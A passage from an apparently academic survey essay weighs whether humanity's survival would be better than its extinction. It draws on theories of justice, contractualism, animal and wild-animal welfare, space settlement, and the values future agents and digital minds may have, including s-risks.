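Valuing justice may weaken the case for survival more than valuing equality does. If promoting justice means only preventing injustice, as Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer have suggested, then a world without people achieves it perfectly. Philosophers also often give justice a priority they don't give equality. John Rawls wrote that an injustice is tolerable only when necessary to avoid a greater one. Anyone who used that rule to rank whole futures would have to prefer extinction to a wonderful future with a single avoidable injustice. But Rawls meant the rule for existing societies, and philosophers have written almost nothing about how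 to add up justice and injustice across populations of different sizes.

Knutzen thinks that moral goals such as fairness are reasons to make institutions just if people exist, but not reasons to keep people existing. On this view, making sure nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it gives no reason for humanity to continue, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could. If Knutzen is right, Parfit's group would be wrong to count progress towards a just world among the reasons for survival. This doesn't answer the argument that injustice makes the future worse, which depends only on the claim that injustices are bad when they occur.

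### Why the living need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose confidence in much of what they do if they knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died, even if they would live a normal life themselves. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone, and even writing music or history could seem less worthwhile. Scheffler thinks the same would happen if humanity became infertile, although nobody would then die early. On his view, our own projects depend on the existence of people who will live after us.

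This gives living people a strong reason to want successors, but it adds less to the value of survival, because some generation has to be the last. If humanity dies out this century, people now alive lose the point of many of their projects. If it survives, a later generation will suffer that loss instead. The loss occurs in both S and E, so it largely cancels out unless the last generation is smaller, better prepared or taken by surprise. Scheffler's claim therefore explains why we care about extinction better than it shows that the world would be worse without us.

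The view that what matters is preserving the things people are attached to also favours a particular kind of future. Knutzen points out that, on this view, each generation could be content with a culture that never changes. By the same reasoning, descendants who cared about nothing we value would be of little use as successors.

Past people made great sacrifices for later generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we would wrong them by letting humanity end, because only future people with lives worth living can make those sacrifices worthwhile. The argument therefore can't justify prolonging a miserable future.

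### What contractualism forbids

Contractualism, as developed by T. M. Scanlon, is a theory of what people owe to each other. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In her 2017 paper *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two.

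On this account, releasing a lethal virus would be very wrong, since its victims could reject any principle that permitted it. If everyone willingly stopped having children, and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one. Scheffler's claim makes that condition harder to meet, because someone whose life's work lost its point might object to the end of humanity even if they would die peacefully in old age.

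Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge an assumption they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that nothing can harm a merely possible person. If they are right, the loss of happy lives could count against extinction. Either way, contractualism doesn't settle the sign of S − E, because a contractualist can hold that a peaceful extinction would wrong nobody and still think a world with humanity in it would be better.

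### How much can the other values weigh?

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that people who appeal to values such as Frick's cannot say how much weight those values have. If humanity will continue indefinitely and every future life will be barely worth living, both Frick and someone who counts only welfare should prefer this to extinction. If every future life instead falls just short of being worth living, Fanciullo expects both to prefer extinction, provided nobody dies early.

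Suppose we start with the better future and make the lives in it bad one at a time until we reach the worse one. If only welfare matters, survival stops being better than extinction when half the lives are bad. On a view that also values humanity in itself, survival might become worse than extinction as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones, but then humanity's value makes a difference only when the numbers are exactly equal. If survival becomes worse later than that, some number of extra bad lives must outweigh humanity's value, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose that number.

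Even if survival and extinction are only roughly comparable over part of the sequence, as a great novel and a great symphony are, survival must still become definitely worse at some point. The only natural place for that point is where the last good life disappears, but Fanciullo finds it incredible that one barely good life among countless bad ones could make the difference.

Fanciullo concedes that the point may exist even if we can't find it, so the argument doesn't show that these values are unreal. The same difficulty also arises outside debates about extinction. Hardly anyone can say exactly how unkind the truth must be to justify a lie, but we don't conclude that only honesty or only kindness matters.

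A more serious difficulty for Frick is that humanity's value does not grow with the number of people. Suppose it is worth 1,000 units, and each future life has a welfare of either +0.1 or −0.1. If total welfare starts at zero, changing a good life to a bad one lowers it by 0.2, so 5,000 changes cancel the 1,000 units. With 10^14 future lives, humanity's value can change whether survival is better than extinction only if average welfare is within about one hundred-billionth of a unit of zero. If the extra value were instead 0.05 units per person, survival would be better as long as more than a quarter of the lives were good. But then humanity's value would increase with the number of people, which Frick wanted to avoid. The alternatives are to make the fixed value astronomically large or to let it grow with the length of history.

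Owen Clifton gives a reason not to rely on welfare alone. A huge dystopia may contain more net happiness than a smaller utopia, yet losing the utopia seems much worse. In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity could explain this and concludes that it cannot. Critics of the total view say that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. Clifton argues that we likewise have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people.

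Fanciullo has since become more sympathetic to some of these views. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) distinguishes views on which humanity's value always counts from views on which it counts only under certain conditions, and concludes that many conditional views escape the earlier objections. For example, if the condition is that future lives are worth living on the whole, humanity's value could be very large in a good future and vanish in a bad one. It could then justify greater sacrifices to protect a good future without ever making a bad one worth having.

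## How animals change the answer

If a pandemic killed every person and spared other species, the animals on factory farms would starve, nobody would breed more, and wildlife would spread back over the fields and cities. There are so many animals that the effect on their welfare could determine whether S − E is positive or negative on any view that counts animal welfare.

### How many animals there are

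Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* summarises United Nations data on land animals killed for food. The number killed rose by about 1.8% between 2022 and 2023, and the great majority were chickens. Such totals leave out some deaths, including those of male chicks in the egg industry, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Official statistics record wild fish by weight, so Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day* uses researchers' estimates of the number killed.

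Estimates of wild animal numbers are very rough. The philosopher O'Brien (2024), who argues that anyone concerned about the long-term future should care about animals in it, cites a range for wild vertebrates in which the highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. The last row of the table is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ratio of insects and spiders to people, multiplied by eight billion.

| Animals | Number | Source |
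| --- | --- | --- |
| Land animals slaughtered in 2023 | 85.4 billion | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish killed each year | 77 to 124 billion | Sentient Media |
| Wild fish caught each year | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Sentient Media |
| Wild vertebrates alive at one time | 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion | O'Brien |
| Insects and spiders alive at one time | Roughly 10^18 to 10^20 | Brauner and Grosse-Holz |

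The first three rows count deaths in a year, and the last two count animals alive at one time. The difference matters because a chicken bred for meat lives about six weeks, so several can live in the same space one after another in a year. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish are alive for each living person. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, state that almost 75% of land vertebrates live on farms, but they seem to have divided a year's slaughter by the number alive at one time. On Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures, there are ten wild birds for every farmed bird and a hundred wild mammals for every farmed mammal.

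Investors are also financing insect farms, mainly for black soldier flies and mealworms, according to *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*. Insects are so small that these farms can hold far more animals than a chicken shed.

### Are animals' lives worth living?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Browning and Veit think that most of these animals probably have lives well below the zero level. Farmers often keep breeding sows in stalls too small to turn around in, and most chickens raised for meat have less than a square foot each. Breeders have selected these chickens to grow so fast that many go lame.

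Writers disagree about the welfare of broilers. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk rate the lives of caged laying hens and pigs as negative, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and broilers as positive. According to Mogensen, they rate broilers' lives as positive because the birds have plenty of food and water, have litter to scratch in, and rarely die before slaughter. Another writer describes broilers that are too top-heavy to stand for long, lie in soiled litter, and develop blisters and sores.

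Most slaughtered land animals are chickens, so whether land farming as a whole produces lives worth living depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. About 5% of broilers die before slaughter, but this low death rate is weaker evidence of good lives than it looks, because broilers live so briefly. At the same rate, about a third of them would die in a year.

The argument that most wild lives are bad starts from how animals reproduce. If a fish lays a million eggs and the population is stable, about two of the offspring will survive to replace their parents. The rest starve, fall ill or get eaten, most of them very young. If they can suffer, they may die painfully after having almost no time to enjoy anything. O'Brien assumes, for reasons like this, that most wild lives are bad, but does not argue for it at length.

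But many of these deaths may be quick, and some of the young may die before they can feel anything. A turtle that reaches adulthood may enjoy decades of eating and basking, and some people would say this makes up for its siblings' early deaths. Browning and Veit think suffering is widespread in the wild, but doubt that it outweighs positive experience.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an undated draft, reviews several defences of the view that nature contains more pleasure than suffering and finds them weak. It argues that natural selection favours pain because punishment generally guides behaviour more effectively than reward. But this doesn't show how much of an animal's life is painful. The evidence leaves open whether the average wild animal's life contains more pleasure than suffering, and the answer depends heavily on how much weight we give to the shortest lives.

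### What human survival changes on Earth

People have reduced many wild populations. Mogensen cites estimates that populations of land vertebrate species have shrunk by an average of 28% over forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. O'Brien cites a 2020 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which found an average decline of 68% since 1970 in the vertebrate populations it monitored.

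These averages don't show how the total number of animals has changed. Suppose a population of 100 elephants falls by 90%, while a population of a million mice grows by 10%. The average change is a 40% fall, but there are almost 100,000 more animals. Some small animals do well in places people have altered, and a warmer climate may let insects spread farther north and south. So people have probably reduced the number of large wild animals, but their effect on the total is less certain.

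On the total view, four quantities determine the value of survival on Earth. Let H be the total welfare of people, F the net suffering on farms, R the number of additional wild animals that would exist without people, and a the average welfare of those animals. Then

S − E = H − F − R × a.

The last term counts in favour of survival if a is negative, because people prevent bad lives, and against it if a is positive, because they prevent good ones. Suppose H is 10, F is 30 and R is 1,000. Survival is then worth 10 − 30 + 50 = 30 if a is −0.05, and 10 − 30 − 50 = −70 if a is +0.05. In this example, survival is good only if a is below −0.02, which means that wild lives have to be at least slightly bad. If people have increased the number of wild animals, R is negative and the effect of a is reversed.

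On O'Brien's estimates, farms cause far more suffering than occurs in the wild. He starts with a deliberately low figure for the wild, assuming that ten trillion animals die each year after one minute of net suffering, which comes to about 19 million years of suffering annually. With a quadrillion deaths, the total is 1.9 billion years. He has calculated elsewhere that animals used for food endure about 16 billion years of suffering annually.

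If wild animals suffered for longer than a minute, the wild could contain as much suffering as farms. With a quadrillion deaths a year, this would take an average of about eight minutes of net suffering per animal. With ten trillion deaths, it would take about 14 hours. Even if the wild contained more suffering than farms, people wouldn't necessarily prevent more suffering than they cause. If people prevented a number of wild deaths equal to a tenth of these totals, the averages needed to offset farming would be ten times as long, or about an hour and a half with a quadrillion deaths and six days with ten trillion.

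Nobody knows whether the average wild animal suffers that much. But farming could end within a few centuries, whereas sentient animals have lived on Earth for about half a billion years and may survive until the planet becomes uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. If people died out, there could be more wild animals, and nobody would be left to relieve their suffering. O'Brien therefore supports efforts to reduce existential risk.

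Animal farming may not end soon. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it would more likely than not shrink or stop, because of growing moral concern and cheaper meat substitutes, but the number of animals slaughtered has continued to rise since they wrote. O'Brien points out that people could still prefer meat they regard as natural even if they could make the same products without animals.

If wild animals' lives are good, the billion years of wild animal life after human extinction count in favour of extinction. But Mogensen notes that there could still be more wild animals over all time if humanity survives, because our descendants might be the only ones able to protect the biosphere as the sun brightens.

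### Weighing people against insects

Adding up the welfare of people and animals requires some way to compare them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space and takes animals with it. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the expected value of this future was positive, because happy people dominated the total. When they used the square root of that number, the expected value was negative, because suffering wild animals dominated.

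The square root makes such a difference because it shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse about 70 million, so one person counts as much as about 1,230 mice when weighted by neuron count, but only about 35 when weighted by its square root. For insects with 100,000 neurons, the number that count as much as one person falls from 860,000 to about 930.

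Even weighting animals by the square root of their neuron count may give small animals too little weight. In an online discussion of *Longtermism and animals*, a commenter reports that one book's estimates of animals' capacity for welfare are close to neuron count raised to the power 0.188. Under that rule, one person counts as much as 13 such insects.

To see how this affects the total, suppose a future has a million insects for each person and, before weighting, each person's welfare is +10 and each insect's is −1. These numbers are invented and don't come from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model.

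| Weight given to each being | Insects that count as much as one person | Total for one person and a million insects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of neurons | 860,000 | +8.8 |
| Square root of that number | 930 | About −1,070 |
| That number to the power 0.188 | 13 | About −77,000 |

In this example, even the positive result depends on there being fewer insects per person than today. There are now at least 100 million insects and spiders per person, and at that ratio the total would be about −106 even with weighting by neuron count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz do expect the ratio of animals to people to fall, including in a future where settlers bring wildlife to other planets.

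The total also depends on the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives. If there is a 60% chance that people raise each insect's welfare from −1 to +1, its expected welfare is +0.2, and the total with square-root weighting rises from about −1,070 to about +226. So giving insects more weight doesn't always count against survival, but it makes it matter more whether insects will live well.

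Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that changes to several of their low-confidence assumptions could reverse the model's results. These assumptions concern the moral weight of insects, the future ratio of insects to people, the welfare of each, and the chance that humanity will improve the lives of wild animals. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting whether the future will be good.

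Browning and Veit find weighting by neuron count unconvincing. They argue that animals' interests would dominate unless each animal counted for implausibly little, though they do not claim that a chicken's interests matter as much as a person's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention another method, weighting each animal's welfare by the probability that it is conscious. One research organisation put this probability at 80% for cows. But an animal that is certainly conscious could still have very faint feelings, so the probability doesn't determine how much its welfare counts.

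### Many small lives against fewer good ones

The total view can favour human extinction even if wild animals' lives are only slightly good. Suppose that ten billion people have a welfare of +100 each, for a total of 10^12. If they died out and a hundred trillion more wild animals lived at +0.02 each as a result, the animals would add 2 × 10^12, which is twice the welfare lost.

Mogensen likens this case to the repugnant conclusion. Parfit originally imagined its vast population as people with nothing but "muzak and potatoes", but later suggested animals with slight pleasures, such as lizards basking in the sun. But on a critical-level view, lives like these could make the world worse, so displacing them would count in favour of human survival.

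Defenders of the total view sometimes answer that the huge population in the repugnant conclusion could never exist. Most estimates of how many people the Earth can support are between 8 and 16 billion. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that such answers fail for animals. Trillions of them already exist, and a mouse needs far fewer resources than a person.

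But the total view wouldn't necessarily favour leaving the planet to wild animals. O'Brien argues that the best world on this view would contain as many members as possible of whichever species turns resources into welfare most efficiently. He uses mice as an example, and expects such a world to have few wild animals. Browning and Veit point out that people could raise large colonies of happy mice for much less than animal farming costs. Someone who accepts the total view might therefore want people to survive so they can create these animals, though hardly anyone plans to do this.

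Lexical total utilitarianism assigns each life two numbers, one for higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, and one for ordinary pleasures and pains, and adds up each kind separately. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because pleasures and pains matter only when two outcomes have equal totals of higher goods.

Suppose the ten billion people are each at (100, 0) and the wild animals are each at (0, 0.02). The people's total is (10^12, 0), which is better than the animals' total however many animals there are.

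This view also rejects what Mogensen calls the negative balancing principle, that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any collection of good ones. Mogensen uses this principle to argue for a threshold. The ordinary total view accepts it, so if a person's welfare is +100 and each broiler chicken's is −1, 101 broilers outweigh the person.

On the lexical view, the person might be at (100, 0) and each broiler at (0, −1). With N broilers, the total is (100, −N), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0) however large N is. If broilers' lives are only slightly bad, someone who accepts this view could say that no number of them would make human extinction desirable. That still wouldn't justify broiler farming, because (100, −N) is worse than (100, 0), a world with the same person and no broilers.

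Mogensen presents this as a possible reply to people who favour extinction because of farming, without committing himself to it. The reply depends on treating a chicken's suffering as entirely separate from the higher goods. If severe pain also lowered the first number by 0.01 for each bird, more than 10,000 birds would outweigh the person. The reply also implies that one good human life could make up for a quadrillion slightly miserable animals, which is hard to accept and would be much harder if the animals were in agony.

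### Wildlife in space

Animals could matter far more to the answer if people settled other planets. Browning and Veit suggest that early settlers might farm animals for protein, or that people might create whole ecosystems to make other planets habitable. O'Brien worries that settlers who left before people on Earth stopped farming animals could keep farming them afterwards.

Wildlife could also spread without settlers. Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets, where some might eventually evolve into animals. O'Brien thinks present or near-future technology would be enough for this. The researcher Tomasik describes a proposal by Michael Mautner, who values life itself and wants to spread as much of it through the galaxy as possible. Spacecraft could also carry microbes by accident, since they are very hard to sterilise completely.

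There are good reasons to doubt that settlers would bring animals. Machines could cross the distances between stars much more easily than living bodies, settlers could probably produce meat without raising animals, and they could enjoy natural landscapes in virtual reality. But even a very small chance of spreading wildlife could matter. Suppose there is a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, that people will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife or simulate as many animals. The expected number of additional Earths full of wildlife is then

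10^-6 × 10^6 = 1.

If these animals would suffer as much as those on Earth, survival could double the expected amount of wild animal suffering.

The usual reply is that our descendants may relieve suffering in the wild. Let W be the amount of wild suffering that would occur on Earth without people, q the probability that our descendants end it, and k the expected amount they cause on other planets, as a multiple of W. The expected total with people is then (1 − q + k) × W, so survival reduces expected wild suffering only if q is greater than k. In the example, k is 1, so survival can't reduce expected suffering even if people are certain to end it on Earth. If the same one-in-a-million chance involved only a thousand planets, k would be 0.001, and survival would reduce expected suffering if q were above 0.1%.

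Neither probability comes from evidence about how civilisations settle space, so the first example can't show that survival is bad for animals. The two probabilities are also connected, because people who cared enough to end wild suffering on Earth would be less likely to create it elsewhere and might relieve it on other planets. Only the planets where suffering continued would count towards k.

It is unclear how likely people are to help wild animals. O'Brien suggests that they could improve animals' lives with gene drives, which spread chosen genes through a wild population. Much of the cost would come before the genes were released, and the benefits might last for a very long time. He expects that learning to do this safely will take decades or centuries. People could give up factory farming because another way of producing meat was cheaper, but changing nature to reduce suffering would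 require a deliberate effort that many conservationists would oppose.

The calculation also leaves out everything good about these futures. On the total view, a million planets of happy animals could outweigh a million planets of miserable ones, and happy people would count too. O'Brien himself suggests that if people learned to give wild animals good lives, they could spread happy animals to other planets. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering would deny that happy lives can make up for miserable ones.

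Life might also have value apart from anyone's welfare. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, responds to O'Brien by bringing in environmental values. But Sivula warns that it could be reckless to risk vast suffering, which is known to be bad, for the sake of ecosystems or the continuation of life, whose value is less certain.

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) argue for banning directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. People who wait can still seed a planet later, but they may be unable to remove life once it has spread. Someone can support this ban without believing that all wild animals on Earth should die, just as they can think it wrong to have a child they intend to abandon without thinking it right to kill orphans.

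O'Brien argues that preventing the spread of wildlife could do a great deal of good even if each effort made only a small difference. On his low estimate of 19 million years of suffering a year, a planet like Earth would contain 19 quadrillion years of suffering over a billion years. Reducing the chance of creating one such planet by 0.1% would prevent an expected 19 trillion years of suffering, more than he estimates farming causes in a thousand years. He therefore recommends international controls on spreading life, strict decontamination of spacecraft and research on helping wild animals, as well as efforts to reduce existential risk. The controls would lower k and the research could raise q, so someone who now thinks survival would be bad for wild animals could help make it good for them.

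## Whether future agents will do more good than harm

Whether future people relieve the suffering of wild animals or carry it to other planets will depend on what they want and how much power they have, as will most things in a long future. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the good in all of history will outweigh the bad. According to Mogensen, Parfit leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants might make the future very good, but his discussion was brief and settled little.

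Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a fuller argument for the same answer. They think the agents who shape the future may not care about what we care about, but are unlikely to want the opposite. "Agents" here means anyone or anything that acts on preferences, including people, their altered descendants and AI systems. If we suppose for now that a universe without humanity has zero value, survival is good if these agents do more good than harm.

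### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed preferences

Parents want their children to be happy even if the parents will never hear about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an other-regarding preference, because it doesn't depend on how the outcome affects the person who has it. Such preferences can also be cruel, as when a soldier hates enemies and wants them to suffer for its own sake. A soldier who wants enemies dead so as to take their land has a self-regarding preference.

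The argument compares future agents' other-regarding preferences with our reflected preferences, the moral preferences we would hold after ideal reflection with full information. If the two are parallel, future agents value what we would value. If they are orthogonal, future agents value things we would be neutral about, and are neutral about what we would value. If they are opposed, future agents value exactly what we would consider bad. The usual example of orthogonal preferences is an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and has no dislike of flourishing life, just as people have no dislike of paperclips.

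Far more possible aims are unrelated to ours than exactly opposed to them, so values that drift at random will probably end up unrelated to ours. If agents think carefully about morality, their values may move towards ours. People's preferences about others are also mostly kind already. Most people would like all humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, and few want suffering in general, while societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them.

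The argument also relies on how much welfare agents could create on purpose. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only a small part of that experience is near its peak. A mind designed purely for happiness might therefore produce orders of magnitude more of it from the same energy. A mind designed for agony could be just as efficient, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far fewer agents to want to create one. They think the good futures will contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, because in most bad futures hardly anyone is trying to make things bad. They don't claim that most futures will be good.

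To see what this requires, let a be the share of resources that agents spend on creating happiness, and b the share they spend on creating suffering. Each unit spent this way produces welfare of g or −g. Everything else they do has side effects worth s per unit. The average value per unit of resources is then

(a − b) × g + (1 − a − b) × s.

In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that agents will spend 40 times as much on preferences parallel to ours as on opposed ones. Suppose that 2% of resources go to parallel preferences (a) and 0.05% to opposed ones (b), and that each unit of resources has a value of 1,000 (g) when spent on the former and −1,000 when spent on the latter. Together, these resources contribute +19.5. The other 98% go to things we don't care about. If their average value per unit (s) is −10, they contribute about −9.8, and the total is about +9.7. If s is −25,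 the total is about −5.

Apart from the ratio of 40, these numbers are invented. Some critics think the ratio should be 10 at most, but that would lower the first total only to about +8.2. So on the total view, the result depends much more on how bad the side effects are than on exactly how rare cruelty is. It also depends on agents being able to get what they want, and on some of them wanting to help others.

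### Control and selection

A society can produce results that almost nobody in it wants. Tomasik, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, writes that "human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present" and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that future agents will have better tools for settling disagreements and reaching compromises. They add that a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space is probably well coordinated. This is some reason to expect powerful agents to treat each other well, but less reason to expect them to treat anyone without power well, since a slave-owning society can be well coordinated too.

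In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that nobody chooses the future. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, competition could determine what happened. In the formula, a and b would then be close to zero, and the future would be good if s is positive and bad if s is negative.

Competition could also change what agents want. Altruism probably evolved because our ancestors couldn't work out when helping others would benefit their own genes. In small groups of relatives, helping often did benefit them, so people who enjoyed it had an advantage. Agents who can plan far ahead could cooperate exactly as much as benefited them, and selection might then favour those who cared only about gaining power and spreading.

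The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that selection would favour patience instead. An agent who wants to do good over the long term also has reason to survive, gather resources and work with others to contain selfish rivals. Carl Shulman argues that in a race to settle space, such an agent would be just slightly slower than one that cared only about expansion. Agents could also agree to stop the competition before it eliminated their other values. Tomasik accepts Christiano's reasoning but doubts that very patient altruists would beat governments and corporations that plan for the medium term.

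Patience alone does not ensure that an agent will do good, however, because an agent can patiently pursue a worthless or cruel goal. Christiano's argument shows that selection need not eliminate compassion, but not that selection favours it.

Future agents might also become more generous because they will be rich. Someone who already has every comfort gains little from buying more, so they could spend most of their money on helping others even if their wish to help is weak. This has hardly happened so far. Forethought puts the wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Selfish wants also may have no limit, since someone might wish to own as many galaxies as possible or fill them with copies of themselves.

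Still, the argument can succeed with very little altruism, since 2% of resources was enough in the example above. Today's billionaires give away a larger share than that, though very little of it goes to anything like creating new happy minds.

### Does reflection improve values?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents will probably reason better about ethics than we do, because they will probably be more intelligent, have more time, and have more philosophy to draw on. They may also know more of the relevant facts. For example, a technology that let people feel what others feel could change their minds about how much animals matter.

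Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful that reflection will lead people to moral agreement. Small differences in moral views could grow with reflection, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Much of today's moral agreement is about health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are the happiest and what kind of mind should have them.

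People may also ignore the results of reflection. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and the owners of superintelligent advisers may do the same. Even an excellent argument might fail to persuade someone who hasn't spent years thinking about the subject. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

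These doubts matter more for whether the future will be nearly as good as possible than for whether it will be better than no future at all. Two people who disagree about which happy minds to create may each think the other is wasting resources, but neither is creating misery.

Orthogonal preferences can still lead to opposed actions. A conservationist may want wild ecosystems to last without wanting animals to suffer, while someone else may want to end wild animal suffering without objecting to ecosystems. Yet they may disagree about whether to protect a forest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that two such people have plenty of room for compromise, for example by keeping the forest and altering the animals so that they suffer less.

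Whether future agents' preferences are parallel to ours also depends on whose reflected preferences count as "ours". A society that spreads through space will probably approve of spreading life. Most people alive now might approve too, but someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could regard this well-meant expansion as a disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that their argument is less convincing for people whose reflected preferences are unusual.

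### Powerless minds and indifference

Most of the harm people cause today comes from indifference. Hardly anyone who buys cheap chicken wants the bird to suffer. Slave owners, too, generally wanted labour rather than suffering. People cause this kind of harm while pursuing other aims, so it happens even though few people want others to suffer.

The same could happen with digital minds, which would run on computers. Agents might create them as workers, subjects in scientific simulations, or characters in entertainment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, if digital minds can be conscious, these powerless minds could greatly outnumber powerful agents and so matter much more to the total.

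Digital minds could also be unable to defend themselves. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens cannot do. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people could design digital minds never to complain. Some of those minds might truly enjoy their work, in which case hedonists would probably count their lives as good, though others might still object to their servitude. Minds that suffer but cannot show it pose a greater risk of making the future bad overall.

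It is unclear how such minds would feel if nobody considered their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report Shulman's suggestions for why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals escape from painful things quickly, so they have to learn as much from a short pain as from a longer pleasure. A single injury can also reduce an animal's number of descendants far more than a single meal can increase it. And pleasures have to fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would do nothing else.

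A mind designed from scratch need not share this imbalance, though a digital copy of a human brain presumably would, at least at first. So the average effect of indifference could depend greatly on which kind of mind turned out to be more useful.

A little concern could prevent much of the harm. Suppose an owner runs a million digital workers, each with a welfare of −10, and making their lives pleasant would reduce output by 1%. An owner who cared slightly might accept that loss. If the owner didn't care at all, someone else could pay them to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a small minority who care about digital minds could greatly improve their treatment through such trades, provided the improvements are cheap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect that agents could avoid most suffering while keeping most of the productivity.

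Factory farming is a reason to be less confident that future agents will do more good than harm. Many people say they care about farmed animals, and some improvements to the animals' lives cost little, yet the number of animals in factory farms has grown enormously. This shows that widespread but mild concern can have little effect. Factory farming is weaker evidence about a much richer society, where the same improvements would cost a far smaller share of income.

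### Three routes to vast suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are unintended results of pursuing some large goal, from agential ones, in which powerful agents cause harm on purpose because of conflict or malice. The three main ways for agents to produce an s-risk are therefore side effects, conflict and malice. The guide also includes natural s-risks, such as suffering among wild animals that nobody intervenes to stop.

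An s-risk, a risk of suffering on a vast scale, could arise as a by-product if agents act on a large enough scale and are indifferent to the suffering they cause, even if no one involved has opposed preferences. For example, they might run trillions of simulations to answer a scientific question without checking whether the simulated creatures can suffer.

Conflict can produce deliberate suffering even if nobody values suffering. Imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer because Bob cared about them. The general argument that opposed preferences are rare is therefore little reassurance here, because Bob's compassion gives Alice a reason to make the threat.

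Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour leaves everyone worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, threats that use only a small fraction of resources could cancel most of the future's value, and in some cases make the future worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

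Malice is the only route to a harmful future that requires agents to want what is bad for others. A single sadistic ruler with control of advanced technology could create minds designed for agony, which would be far worse per unit of resources than neglected digital workers. The chance of this may be small, but it can't be estimated well from how rare sadism is in the general population. If cruelty helps people gain or keep power, it will be more common among rulers.

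Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Even if they are right, the worst s-risks could still be much less likely than extinction, provided that most s-risks fall well short of the worst case.

### Is value harder to create than suffering?

Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. They also want knowledge, real friends, achievement and some control over their lives. If such things matter as well as pleasure, a very good future must contain many different goods, whereas intense pain alone can make a future terrible. Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which may be good but not very good, with a world of intense physical pain, which would be far worse than nothing.

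This weakens the argument from deliberate creation. If g is 1,000 for agony but only 100 for the happiness that agents are likely to produce, the first term of the formula is 0.02 × 100 − 0.0005 × 1,000 = 1.5 instead of 19.5. With side effects of −10, the total is then about −8.3. Agents who try to do good still outnumber cruel ones by 40 to one, but the good they do is smaller than the harm that indifferent agents cause as a side effect.

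Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can reject the objection, since a world of mindless bliss would be excellent on that view. The objection is also weaker if agents who care about others share our other values, because they would be trying to create the whole combination of things we value. It applies mainly to people who think value is complex but expect future agents to produce a great deal of it without aiming for it.

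### A narrow target

The series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Moorhouse) argues that only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways the future could realistically go. On this scale, a future at 0.1 is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

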